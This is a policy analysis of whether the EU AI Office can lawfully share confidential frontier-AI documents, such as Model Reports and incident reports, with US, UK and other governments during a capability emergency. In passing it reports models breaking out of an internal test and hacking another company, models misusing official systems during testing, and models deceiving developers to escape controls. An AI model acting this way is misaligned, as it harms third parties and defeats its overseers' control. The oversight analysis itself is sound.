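# Sharing the EU's Confidential Frontier AI Information with the US, UK and Other Governments

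## The AI Office, its counterparts abroad and the question of sharing

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products. Companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market ("providers" in the Act) must document them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Much of the information they send to the AI Office is confidential.

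Other governments have no automatic right to see the AI Office's confidential information about frontier models. Several, above all the United States and the United Kingdom, run their own institutes for testing advanced models and would want this information if a model suddenly proved dangerous. Whether they can have it depends on EU law, the EU's agreements with each country, and the kind of body that would receive it.

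### What the AI Office is and whom it supervises

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, quotes the legal definition, under which the AI Office is a "function" of the Commission, with sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission therefore holds any document in the AI Office's files and answers for any decision to send it abroad.

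The AI Office is also small for its job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* overview lists more than 125 staff in six units, only one of which is called "AI Safety". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the office significantly underresourced and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

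The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That threshold was already low in 2025, when CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as exceeding it. The strongest models have grown considerably since. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute used, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

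A company is covered if it places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. It can do so through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), a download, a cloud service or a finished product. Since July 2026, when an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect, the AI Office has also had exclusive competence over most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, according to the European Commission's text of the amended *Article 75*. The AI Office's files can therefore cover a company's chatbot or agent as well as the underlying model.

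### The Code of Practice

The AI Act is vague about how a provider should "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a Framework for managing severe risks across its models and a Model Report on each one, and sends both to the AI Office.

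Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed.

The AI Act gives only formal European standards a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators take adherence as proof of compliance. CSET wrote that the Code also offers this presumption, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, correctly says that codes of practice do not. Signatories get a weaker benefit, as the Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code, while providers that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

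The duties behind the material are statutory, which matters to anyone who wants to share it. A provider that leaves the Code must still assess risks and report incidents to the AI Office. Meta must do so too, though its documents may look quite different from a Model Report.

### The powers since 2 August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It now can, although providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

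The AI Office's powers increase in stages, starting with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand documentation and any other information it needs. If the answers are insufficient, or if it has to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93 it can require safeguards where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. At any of these stages the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue binding.

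Fines back all of this up. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at over €9 billion. (Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access. Article 101, which governs these fines, contains no such lower tier, and the Future of Life Institute lists refusals alongside the other grounds for the full fine.)

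According to the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. Some of what it knows about frontier models will therefore have come from conversations and voluntary submissions rather than formal demands.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can press the AI Office to act. If a majority of its members issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. That is quick for a regulator, but slow if the model is already causing harm.

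All of these powers are also limited to the EU market. If the AI Office has a model recalled, the model can still run in the UK, Canada and the US. This is the clearest argument for telling other governments what prompted the recall.

### The likely recipients

Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which covers exchanging confidential information with countries outside the EU, refers to those countries' "regulatory authorities". Most of the bodies that the EU would naturally call in an emergency are not regulatory authorities.

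**United States.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre's website now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about the centre still use the older name.

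CAISI is a testing body that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or fine it for refusing. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) entry on the 5 May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

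Two things make CAISI an awkward recipient. One of its official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and the drafters presumably had the AI Act in mind. The centre's independence is also in doubt. An Associated Press story of November 2026, published as *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), reported that CAISI officials had begun giving White House staff informal reports, and that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A European official would have to assume that a file sent to CAISI might be passed on.

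Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a second, more secretive US channel, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and the government then asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. This too is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. At federal level, the US has testers and intelligence agencies but no regulator of frontier models comparable to the AI Office.

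**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, which includes "sharing findings with allies". It is probably the most experienced tester on this list, but it has no statutory power over developers, who give it access to their models voluntarily.

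**The other five.** None of these is a regulator either.

- Canada's AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, is a research body under the federal industry department. Confusingly, its acronym is also CAISI.
- Japan's institute, set up in February 2024, sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency and works on evaluation methods and guidance.
- Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.
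- South Korea's institute belongs to a state research organisation, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. South Korea does have an AI law with binding duties, in force since January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it.
- Australia announced its institute in November 2025, inside the industry department, to test models and advise the regulators that already exist.

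South Korea has a ministry with enforcement powers alongside its testing institute, and sending the file to that ministry instead could be one way round the problem. The UK and the US have no obvious equivalent.

### What counts as a capability emergency

A capability emergency is sudden evidence that a model can cause, or is causing, large-scale harm, requiring governments to act within hours or days. It is not a legal term, and the AI Act contains no emergency procedure under that name. The harms are roughly those that the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists for systemic-risk models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The notice also lists threats to fundamental rights, but these rarely require such a fast response.

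The time limit is the most important part of this definition. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Months are enough to negotiate an agreement, so this warning, though alarming, did not describe a capability emergency. It would have done so if the alliance had learned that a particular model could already do this and would reach customers within days.

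The value of sharing also depends on whether the harm has begun. Once an attack is under way, many governments can see its effects, even if they cannot tell which model is behind it. A dangerous capability found in testing may be known only to the provider and the authority that has read the test results. Sharing is most valuable in the second case, which is also when the provider has the most to lose from it.

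*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in April 2025, includes a short passage on sharing frontier AI information with allies. By May 2027 an American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-3, a model that outperforms the best human programmers, and uses it only in-house. The President has been briefed, but America's allies know nothing about it. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK institute before deployment, but it "defined deployment to only include external deployment, so London remains in the dark." In August the White House gives its Five Eyes allies some information and limited access to Agent-3. By October, after a press leak about its successor, Agent-4, the allies realise that they have been looking at obsolete models, and European leaders publicly accuse the US of creating a rogue AI.

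This is fiction, and its forecasters have since pushed back some of their dates. But the weak point in the agreement is realistic, because a company that makes a voluntary promise can limit what it covers by interpreting the key word narrowly.

The EU might have known more than the UK. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market even when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties. OpenBrain's lawyers would argue that using a model to research the next one doesn't meet that test, and only the EU's Court of Justice could decide the question. The duty to notify might apply sooner, since it starts when a provider knows that a model will cross the compute threshold. If OpenBrain meant to sell Agent-3 in Europe, the AI Office should have learned that the model existed, though not necessarily what it could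 do.

### Facts about American companies in European files

Most frontier AI companies are American, and the AI Office has the power to make them answer its questions. The British and Canadian governments depend on what the firms choose to show them, so the AI Office may hold facts about American firms that those governments lack. Even the US government may lack some of these facts, because its own access is voluntary and a company can send the AI Office a Model Report that it has never given to CAISI. But CAISI and AISI have tested models hands-on, in some cases before release, and may know more about what a given model can do than an AI Office official with a long report about it.

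The question is whether, and how, a European regulator may give foreign governments the secrets of companies that are mostly not European, fast enough to be useful. Anyone arranging such a transfer, or judging one afterwards, does best to start with what the AI Office holds and what the other government already has, because there is no need to negotiate over information that government has already seen. The legal basis comes next, followed by the agreements in force with the country concerned. If the necessary confidentiality arrangement is missing, someone has to draft it. The choice of what to send, and in what form, comes after these steps, because a warning alone may need far less legal cover than a full report. Political resistance in Washington, London and Brussels can still stop a lawful transfer. The last step is to work out how many days each route would take.

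## Listing what the AI Office holds and what other governments already have

The AI Office receives some documents on a timetable and others irregularly. The timetable comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The chapter has ten commitments with numbered "measures", which officials and companies tend to refer to by number.

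The timetable binds only signatories. Meta and others that have not signed must report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act, which does not set a number of days.

### Frameworks and Model Reports

The AI Office usually receives a signatory's Framework first. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of "confirming" the Framework, which means approving it internally. The company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. The AI Office should have a new signatory's Framework by about a week before the model comes out. The same five-day deadline applies to updates.

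Much of a typical Framework is already public, because the large American developers publish their safety policies. Two items in the confidential version are more useful. First, for each risk that it divides into tiers of severity, the company estimates when it will have a model exceeding the highest tier it has reached so far. A government preparing for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities would want that date, and so would a competitor. Second, the company describes whether and how outsiders, "including governments", influence its decisions to develop or release a model. The British or Canadian government could learn from this how much influence the US government has over those decisions.

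The Model Report is far more sensitive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the published text of the Code's safety rules, requires the report to include all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samples from a test of biological knowledge could themselves be dangerous. The company must also compare the risks when its safeguards are in place with the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do. It must also describe its defences against theft, and that description would help a thief.

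The Model Report should also include outside evaluators' reports, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. An official who wants to forward a complete Model Report may therefore need to ask the evaluators, as well as the provider, for permission.

The last part of Measure 7.3 covers the future. The company outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how later versions may differ in what they can do. Measure 7.5 adds whatever the AI Office needs to understand how the model changes the risk landscape as a whole. The examples include:

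- scaling laws (regular relations between, say, computing power and performance) that suggest new ways of improving models;
- new architectures that are much more capable or efficient;
- signs that humans can no longer follow the model's written reasoning as well as before;
- techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites.

The first two are close to being an AI company's most valuable trade secrets. The third is a safety warning with little commercial value, so a company might readily agree to let another government see it. The fourth matters to any government that hopes to track frontier training by watching large data centres.

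The company must submit the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, but Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report with its justification for accepting the risks and the Measure 7.5 information. The interim report need not include the evaluation results, so for up to three weeks after release the AI Office may have the company's argument that the model is safe without the evidence for it. If the model proves dangerous in that time, the AI Office will have to ask for the results before it can share any with other governments.

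Model Reports also go out of date. A signatory must update its report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and must send the update within five business days of confirming it. It must also normally provide an updated report on its most capable models every six months. Anyone sending a Model Report abroad should check the version number and changelog first.

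### Serious incident reports

Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for an initial report, according to the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or a model's copying itself out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights.

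Companies must report an event if they reasonably suspect that their model was involved. But the deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be long after the event. Companies can also take longer "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root-cause analysis, including the inputs used and the safeguards that failed, can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This order suits international sharing rather well. In the first days, when speed matters most, the file holds mostly facts that help other governments protect themselves, and details that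 could help someone repeat the attack tend to arrive weeks later.

The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss can force an update of the Model Report, which the company should complete "within a reasonable amount of time" and then send within five business days. The AI Office is therefore slowest to learn about dangerous capabilities that a company finds in testing, before they have hurt anyone, which is when a warning to other governments would be worth most.

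### Information that arrives outside the timetable

**Answers to information requests.** The Commission sets the deadline in each Article 91 request, as it did in those it sent in 2026. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep certain material ready for such requests, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasoning behind key safety decisions. They must keep the model documentation for at least ten years after release. Answers can be more sensitive than a Model Report, because the AI Office asks for what the company left out of the report. But the AI Office can also word a question so that the answer contains only what another government will need.

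**The AI Office's own evaluations** also have no fixed timetable. The Office writes up the results itself and can separate a finding about what a model can do from the method that produced it. Confidentiality still applies because the Office obtained the findings through access to a company's model. With so few safety staff, it will probably have results for a handful of models at most.

**Whistleblower tips.** When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs of the drafting groups asked for a dedicated channel for employees to report to the AI Office. The AI Office opened an encrypted one that November. A tip can arrive at any time and may be wrong, but it may also be the AI Office's only information about a model that a company has kept internal. Sharing a tip with the government of the country where the source and their employer are based could expose the source even if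 the AI Office removes their name, because only a few engineers may know the fact in question.

**Alerts from the Scientific Panel.** A qualified alert must give the panel's reasons for suspecting a risk. An alert based on published research could be the least secret item in the file and the easiest to share, but one that draws on documents the Commission obtained for the panel needs the same protection as those documents.

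### Redactions that national security laws require

Measure 7.7 lets a signatory remove passages from its Model Report or an update only if the removals are "required by national security laws" that bind the company. It does not limit this exception to the laws of EU countries, and for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the laws that matter most are American.

The exception covers only the Model Report. Measure 1.4 requires an unredacted Framework, and Measure 9.2 allows redactions in incident reports only where other EU law requires them. An American company could therefore have to leave a finding out of its Model Report. If the same capability then caused a disaster, the company might have to describe it to the AI Office within days, and the Code has no provision for resolving that conflict.

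Some redactions would be reasonable. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons regardless of who produces it, so a company that tests whether its model can help design one may be unable to send the model's answers to the AI Office.

But a government could also use the exception to keep facts from the EU. The simplest way would be to move a test into a classified setting. The United States already has one in the National Security Agency's voluntary process for measuring the cyber capabilities of new models. If the agency found that a model could break into power grids and classified the result, the company's cleared staff might know the result but be unable to report it. The government could also classify the company's contract work for it, or argue that export controls on sensitive technology count as national security law.

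The AI Office might not notice what is missing. Measure 7.7 doesn't oblige the company to name the law in question or state how much it has removed, and a finding that never entered the Model Report leaves no visible redaction. The Office could sensibly start by asking for a list of redactions with the legal basis for each, which the company could probably provide without revealing any of the content.

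The word "required" limits all this, because a government's wish, or a company's promise to respect it, is not enough. The White House's request that developers withhold new models from the UK's institute would not have qualified. Neither would the accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026, which he has called "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

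The AI Office could also demand a redacted passage under Article 91 of the AI Act, which has no matching exception. The company might face a fine in Europe for refusing or prosecution in the US for complying. If the Office tested the model under Article 92 instead, there would be less legal risk because the results would be produced in Europe. However, the Office would struggle to reproduce a test that relied on the NSA's hacking tools.

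How this secrecy affects sharing depends on which government imposed it. If the US classified a finding, the US government already has it and loses nothing if the European file omits it. Britain, Japan or South Korea would receive a file without that finding, which may concern the emergency itself. Other governments could also impose secrecy. France could invoke its secrecy laws over Mistral AI, and British law may also bind Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

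### Unreleased models

It matters more each year whether any of this applies to models that a company has built but not released. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models companies use internally will usually be more capable than those they sell, and may run with fewer safeguards.

Küsters defends the narrow reading in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The paper discusses the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked another company. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In his view, the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market, so the breach had "no clear reporting channel to the AI Office". Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where accident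 investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

The Act's definitions strengthen his case. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from the definition of "general-purpose AI model". If such a model isn't legally a general-purpose model, it can hardly be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

The wider reading relies on other parts of the same law. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code's first recital also covers development before release, and in Commitment 9 signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".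 Providers may also have to notify the Commission about a model's training compute well before release. It would be odd for the law to require this notice but not a report of damage the model does in testing.

Each of these points has an answer. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, and a voluntary code cannot extend a statute. The duties that apply before release may exist only because a release is planned.

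The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This might support the wider reading when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company, because the attack happens in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as trials that a provider plans outside the laboratory, and an escape is unplanned.

On balance, the wider reading is persuasive for a model being prepared for the EU market and for a new version of one already there, while the narrow reading is stronger for a research model that its developer never intends to release. The reporting duty should also apply to models that a company uses only internally but needs for its products, since the Commission's guidelines treat those as placed on the market. The Commission could reduce the remaining uncertainty with further guidance, as Küsters urges.

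Companies may report incidents even if the rules do not require it. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the July breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The notification was useful, but it does not prove that OpenAI was required to make it, and another company might decide differently. A foreign government should therefore not assume that the AI Office knows about the most dangerous model in a company's data centre.

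### What other governments receive directly

Three American states have passed laws that require reports from frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena find very narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

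This leaves out incidents such as the July breach, which Californian officials judged to be below the state's threshold, according to GovAI. Under the Code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach of that kind within five days even if nobody is hurt, provided that the duty covers the model.

The state reports also lack detail, since companies must give little more than a date and a short summary, but they can be due sooner than the European ones. New York will give companies 72 hours to report, while the Code allows 10 days for a death, so New York could learn of a fatal incident a week before the AI Office does. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

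Companies must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The AI Office may lack this information because Article 2(8) may put it, among other things, out of the EU's reach. But Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing such information, which they find confusing, since the federal government would have to deal with a national security threat. The federal government may therefore lack information that California holds.

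The federal government made its own demand on 9 October 2026, in a statement by the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full. Anthropic had just told the government that its models had misused official systems during testing. The statement says that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional". It does not define an incident, list what a report should contain, cite a statute or set a penalty. A company that ignored it would risk angering the administration, which may be a stronger deterrent than some fines, but the statement does not create a legal duty.

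The US government has since started to build a system around the demand. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that, at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing the reporting process. Stan adds that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at this meeting, held on 15 October, and that the meeting started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach, which would end in mid-February 2027.

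A day later, the US government's standards body, NIST, and two of its security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ninth practice, "Notify Government", covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break through its operator's limits. NSA (2026) gave examples such as an agent moving sensitive data to a system where it doesn't belong. An incident doesn't have to cause harm to meet the definition, and the guidance is written for training and testing. These are almost exactly the incidents that the EU's rules may miss, but the practices are voluntary.

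Washington may soon receive more information through the accord of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the White House sees the audits, it will have something closer to a Model Report than anything it receives now.

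Voluntary testing by CAISI, the NSA and Britain's AISI is the other direct source. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the NSA's process does not let the government approve or block a launch. AISI's access depends on the US government allowing it as well as on the companies, as became clear in 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that the Trump administration would again let developers give AISI new models before release.

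| Source | Who receives it | What arrives, and when | Legal force | What EU files could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Short incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries of risks from internal use | Binding since January 2026 | Test results, root causes, cyber breaches that injure nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | State regulators | Short incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 | As for California |
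| Illinois, SB 315 | State authorities | Short incident reports; companies must also undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 | Binding from the start of 2027 | As for California, and detailed risk reports before the audits begin |
| Federal demand of 9 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Whatever a company discloses, "immediately" | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty | Fixed contents, follow-up reports, root causes |
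| CAISI testing | US Commerce Department | Its own measurements of a model's capabilities, sometimes before release | Voluntary | Development plans, theft defences, incident reports |
| AISI testing | UK science and technology department | Its own measurements of a model's capabilities, sometimes before release | Voluntary | Development plans, theft defences, incident reports |

### Who would gain most

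The US federal government would gain least from European files on American companies, because it already has its own tests, a classified channel and the attention of every chief executive concerned. Those files may still contain things it lacks, such as a company's plans for the next six months, or an incident that the company reported to Brussels under EU law but withheld from Washington because no law required disclosure there. Files on other countries' companies could be worth more to it, because American officials have much less influence over Mistral AI and the Chinese developers. If the AI Office had obtained the risk assessments of a leading Chinese model, CAISI would learn far more from them than from another document about ChatGPT.

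For Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia, nearly everything in the AI Office's files would be new. South Korea at least has a binding AI law of its own. But these countries' institutes have less experience than AISI in testing frontier models, and in the first days of an emergency a clear warning would probably help them almost as much as a Model Report.

The United Kingdom has the most to gain. AISI has the staff to check a Model Report and find its weak points, and it can test the model if the company agrees. But no British law obliges a frontier developer to give AISI a risk assessment or an incident report, and AISI's access to new models depends on companies that have to consider what the White House wants. Testing a model's capabilities also doesn't reveal how well the company guards the weights, what it plans to build next, or what the model has recently done in someone else's network.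 The AI Office has a legal right to ask about all three.

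## Finding a legal ground for sending confidential information abroad

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the AI Office to keep documents such as Model Reports confidential, so the Office may not share one with AISI or CAISI merely because they would find it useful. Only Article 78(5) expressly permits sending such documents outside the EU. It requires a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned and a "regulatory authority" to receive the file, with no exception for emergencies. If these conditions are not met, the Office's safest options are to get the provider's consent or to send a warning that contains no confidential information.

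### Which version applies, and since when

Article 78 took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 113(b) lists it among the provisions that apply from that date, according to the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has the same wording, copied from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page incorrectly gives 2 August 2026, the general starting date for the AI Act. Providers' duties also began on 2 August 2025, so Article 78 covers everything they have sent the AI Office under those duties.

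The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not amend Article 78. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes directly from Article 77 to Article 95. Holistic AI's *Article 78* page, which the company checked against the consolidated text, also reports no change since adoption.

### What the AI Office must keep secret

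Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code;
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

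Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply these rules to what providers of general-purpose models submit. Only the item on business information protects the provider's own interests. Even if a company agrees to let the AI Office send its test results on pathogens to five governments, the Office must still consider whether doing so would endanger the public.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) also places a personal duty on EU officials not to disclose information covered by "professional secrecy", particularly about companies, even after they leave their jobs. The AI Act is a regulation and cannot override the treaty, but EU courts read the two together, so a disclosure that the Act permits should not breach Article 339. This does not protect an AI Office employee who informally emails a file to a friend at AISI.

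The Commission has had to pay damages for mishandling confidential information. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave it evidence of the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later handed the company documents that helped to identify him, and Switzerland convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held the Commission liable for half of his losses. The case is relevant to any decision about sending a whistleblower's tip to the country where the whistleblower works.

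EU law protects less information as secret than companies tend to assume. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), the EU's General Court set three conditions for professional secrecy: only a limited number of people know the information, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. A training method or a company's plan for preventing theft easily meets all three. The fact that a model can shut down a power grid may not meet the third, because it is hard to see why a company's interest in hiding it deserves protection. In the same case, the court refused to protect a fined company's interest in concealing the details of its illegal conduct.

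The company's own label does not settle the matter either. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse someone an explanation. An authority or court had to weigh the interests. The case was about data protection rights, which foreign governments don't have, but it supports the view that the AI Office, subject to the courts, decides what is a trade secret. (Gauci also quotes a clause in Article 78 about not hindering enforcement. The enacted text has no such clause.)

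### Limits on collecting and reusing information

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The AI Office therefore cannot demand a document solely because the British government wants it, or keep old files in case an ally later asks for them. A foreign recipient should also expect to delete its copy.

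The Omnibus explicitly limits how the AI Office may use information about the AI systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75a(8), the Office may use information it collects under that Article only "for the purpose of this Regulation". No equivalent sentence covers information about models, but the deletion rule suggests a similar limit. The Court of Justice has also long restricted the reuse of companies' information in competition cases.

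The Act aims to support a working internal market and protect health, safety and fundamental rights in the Union, so a transfer made only to protect Americans would be open to challenge. In most capability emergencies, the transfer can easily be justified as protecting Europeans. For example, if a model running in a Virginia data centre is attacking European hospitals, telling the US government protects Europeans because only the US can order the data centre to act. The official who approves the transfer should record that reason.

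Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities in the EU have exchanged in confidence with one another or with the Commission. The AI Office must consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it. The paragraph also mentions high-risk systems used by police, border or asylum authorities, but it is badly drafted, and it is unclear whether the whole duty applies only to those systems or whether they merely trigger an additional duty to consult the user. It is safer to consult the national authority every time. This should rarely cause a long delay, because the authority has no veto and most frontier files come directly from providers.

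### The conditions for sending information to another country

Paragraph 5 says that the Commission and member states "may exchange" confidential information with other countries, so no foreign government can demand anything under it. An exchange must meet five conditions:

1. It must be necessary. If a two-page summary would let AISI respond, the AI Office will struggle to justify sending a full Model Report.
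2. It must comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. One is the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, which obliges members to protect trade secrets.
3. The recipient must be one of the country's "regulatory authorities".
4. A confidentiality arrangement must already exist. A promise to sign one next month does not count, and an arrangement between, say, France and the UK would not obviously cover the Commission.
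5. The arrangement must guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". The Act does not define "adequate" or require the Commission to adopt a formal decision on it, as it does when it finds another country's data protection adequate.

These conditions are stricter than those in some comparable EU laws. The drafters seem to have adapted wording from the EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, has a similar article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces.

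| | Medical devices, 2017 | AI Act, 2024 | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When authorities may reveal trade secrets | When disclosure is in the public interest | In the cases listed in the Trade Secrets Directive | In the cases listed in the Trade Secrets Directive |
| Information from a national authority | Needs its prior agreement | Needs prior consultation | Needs its prior agreement |
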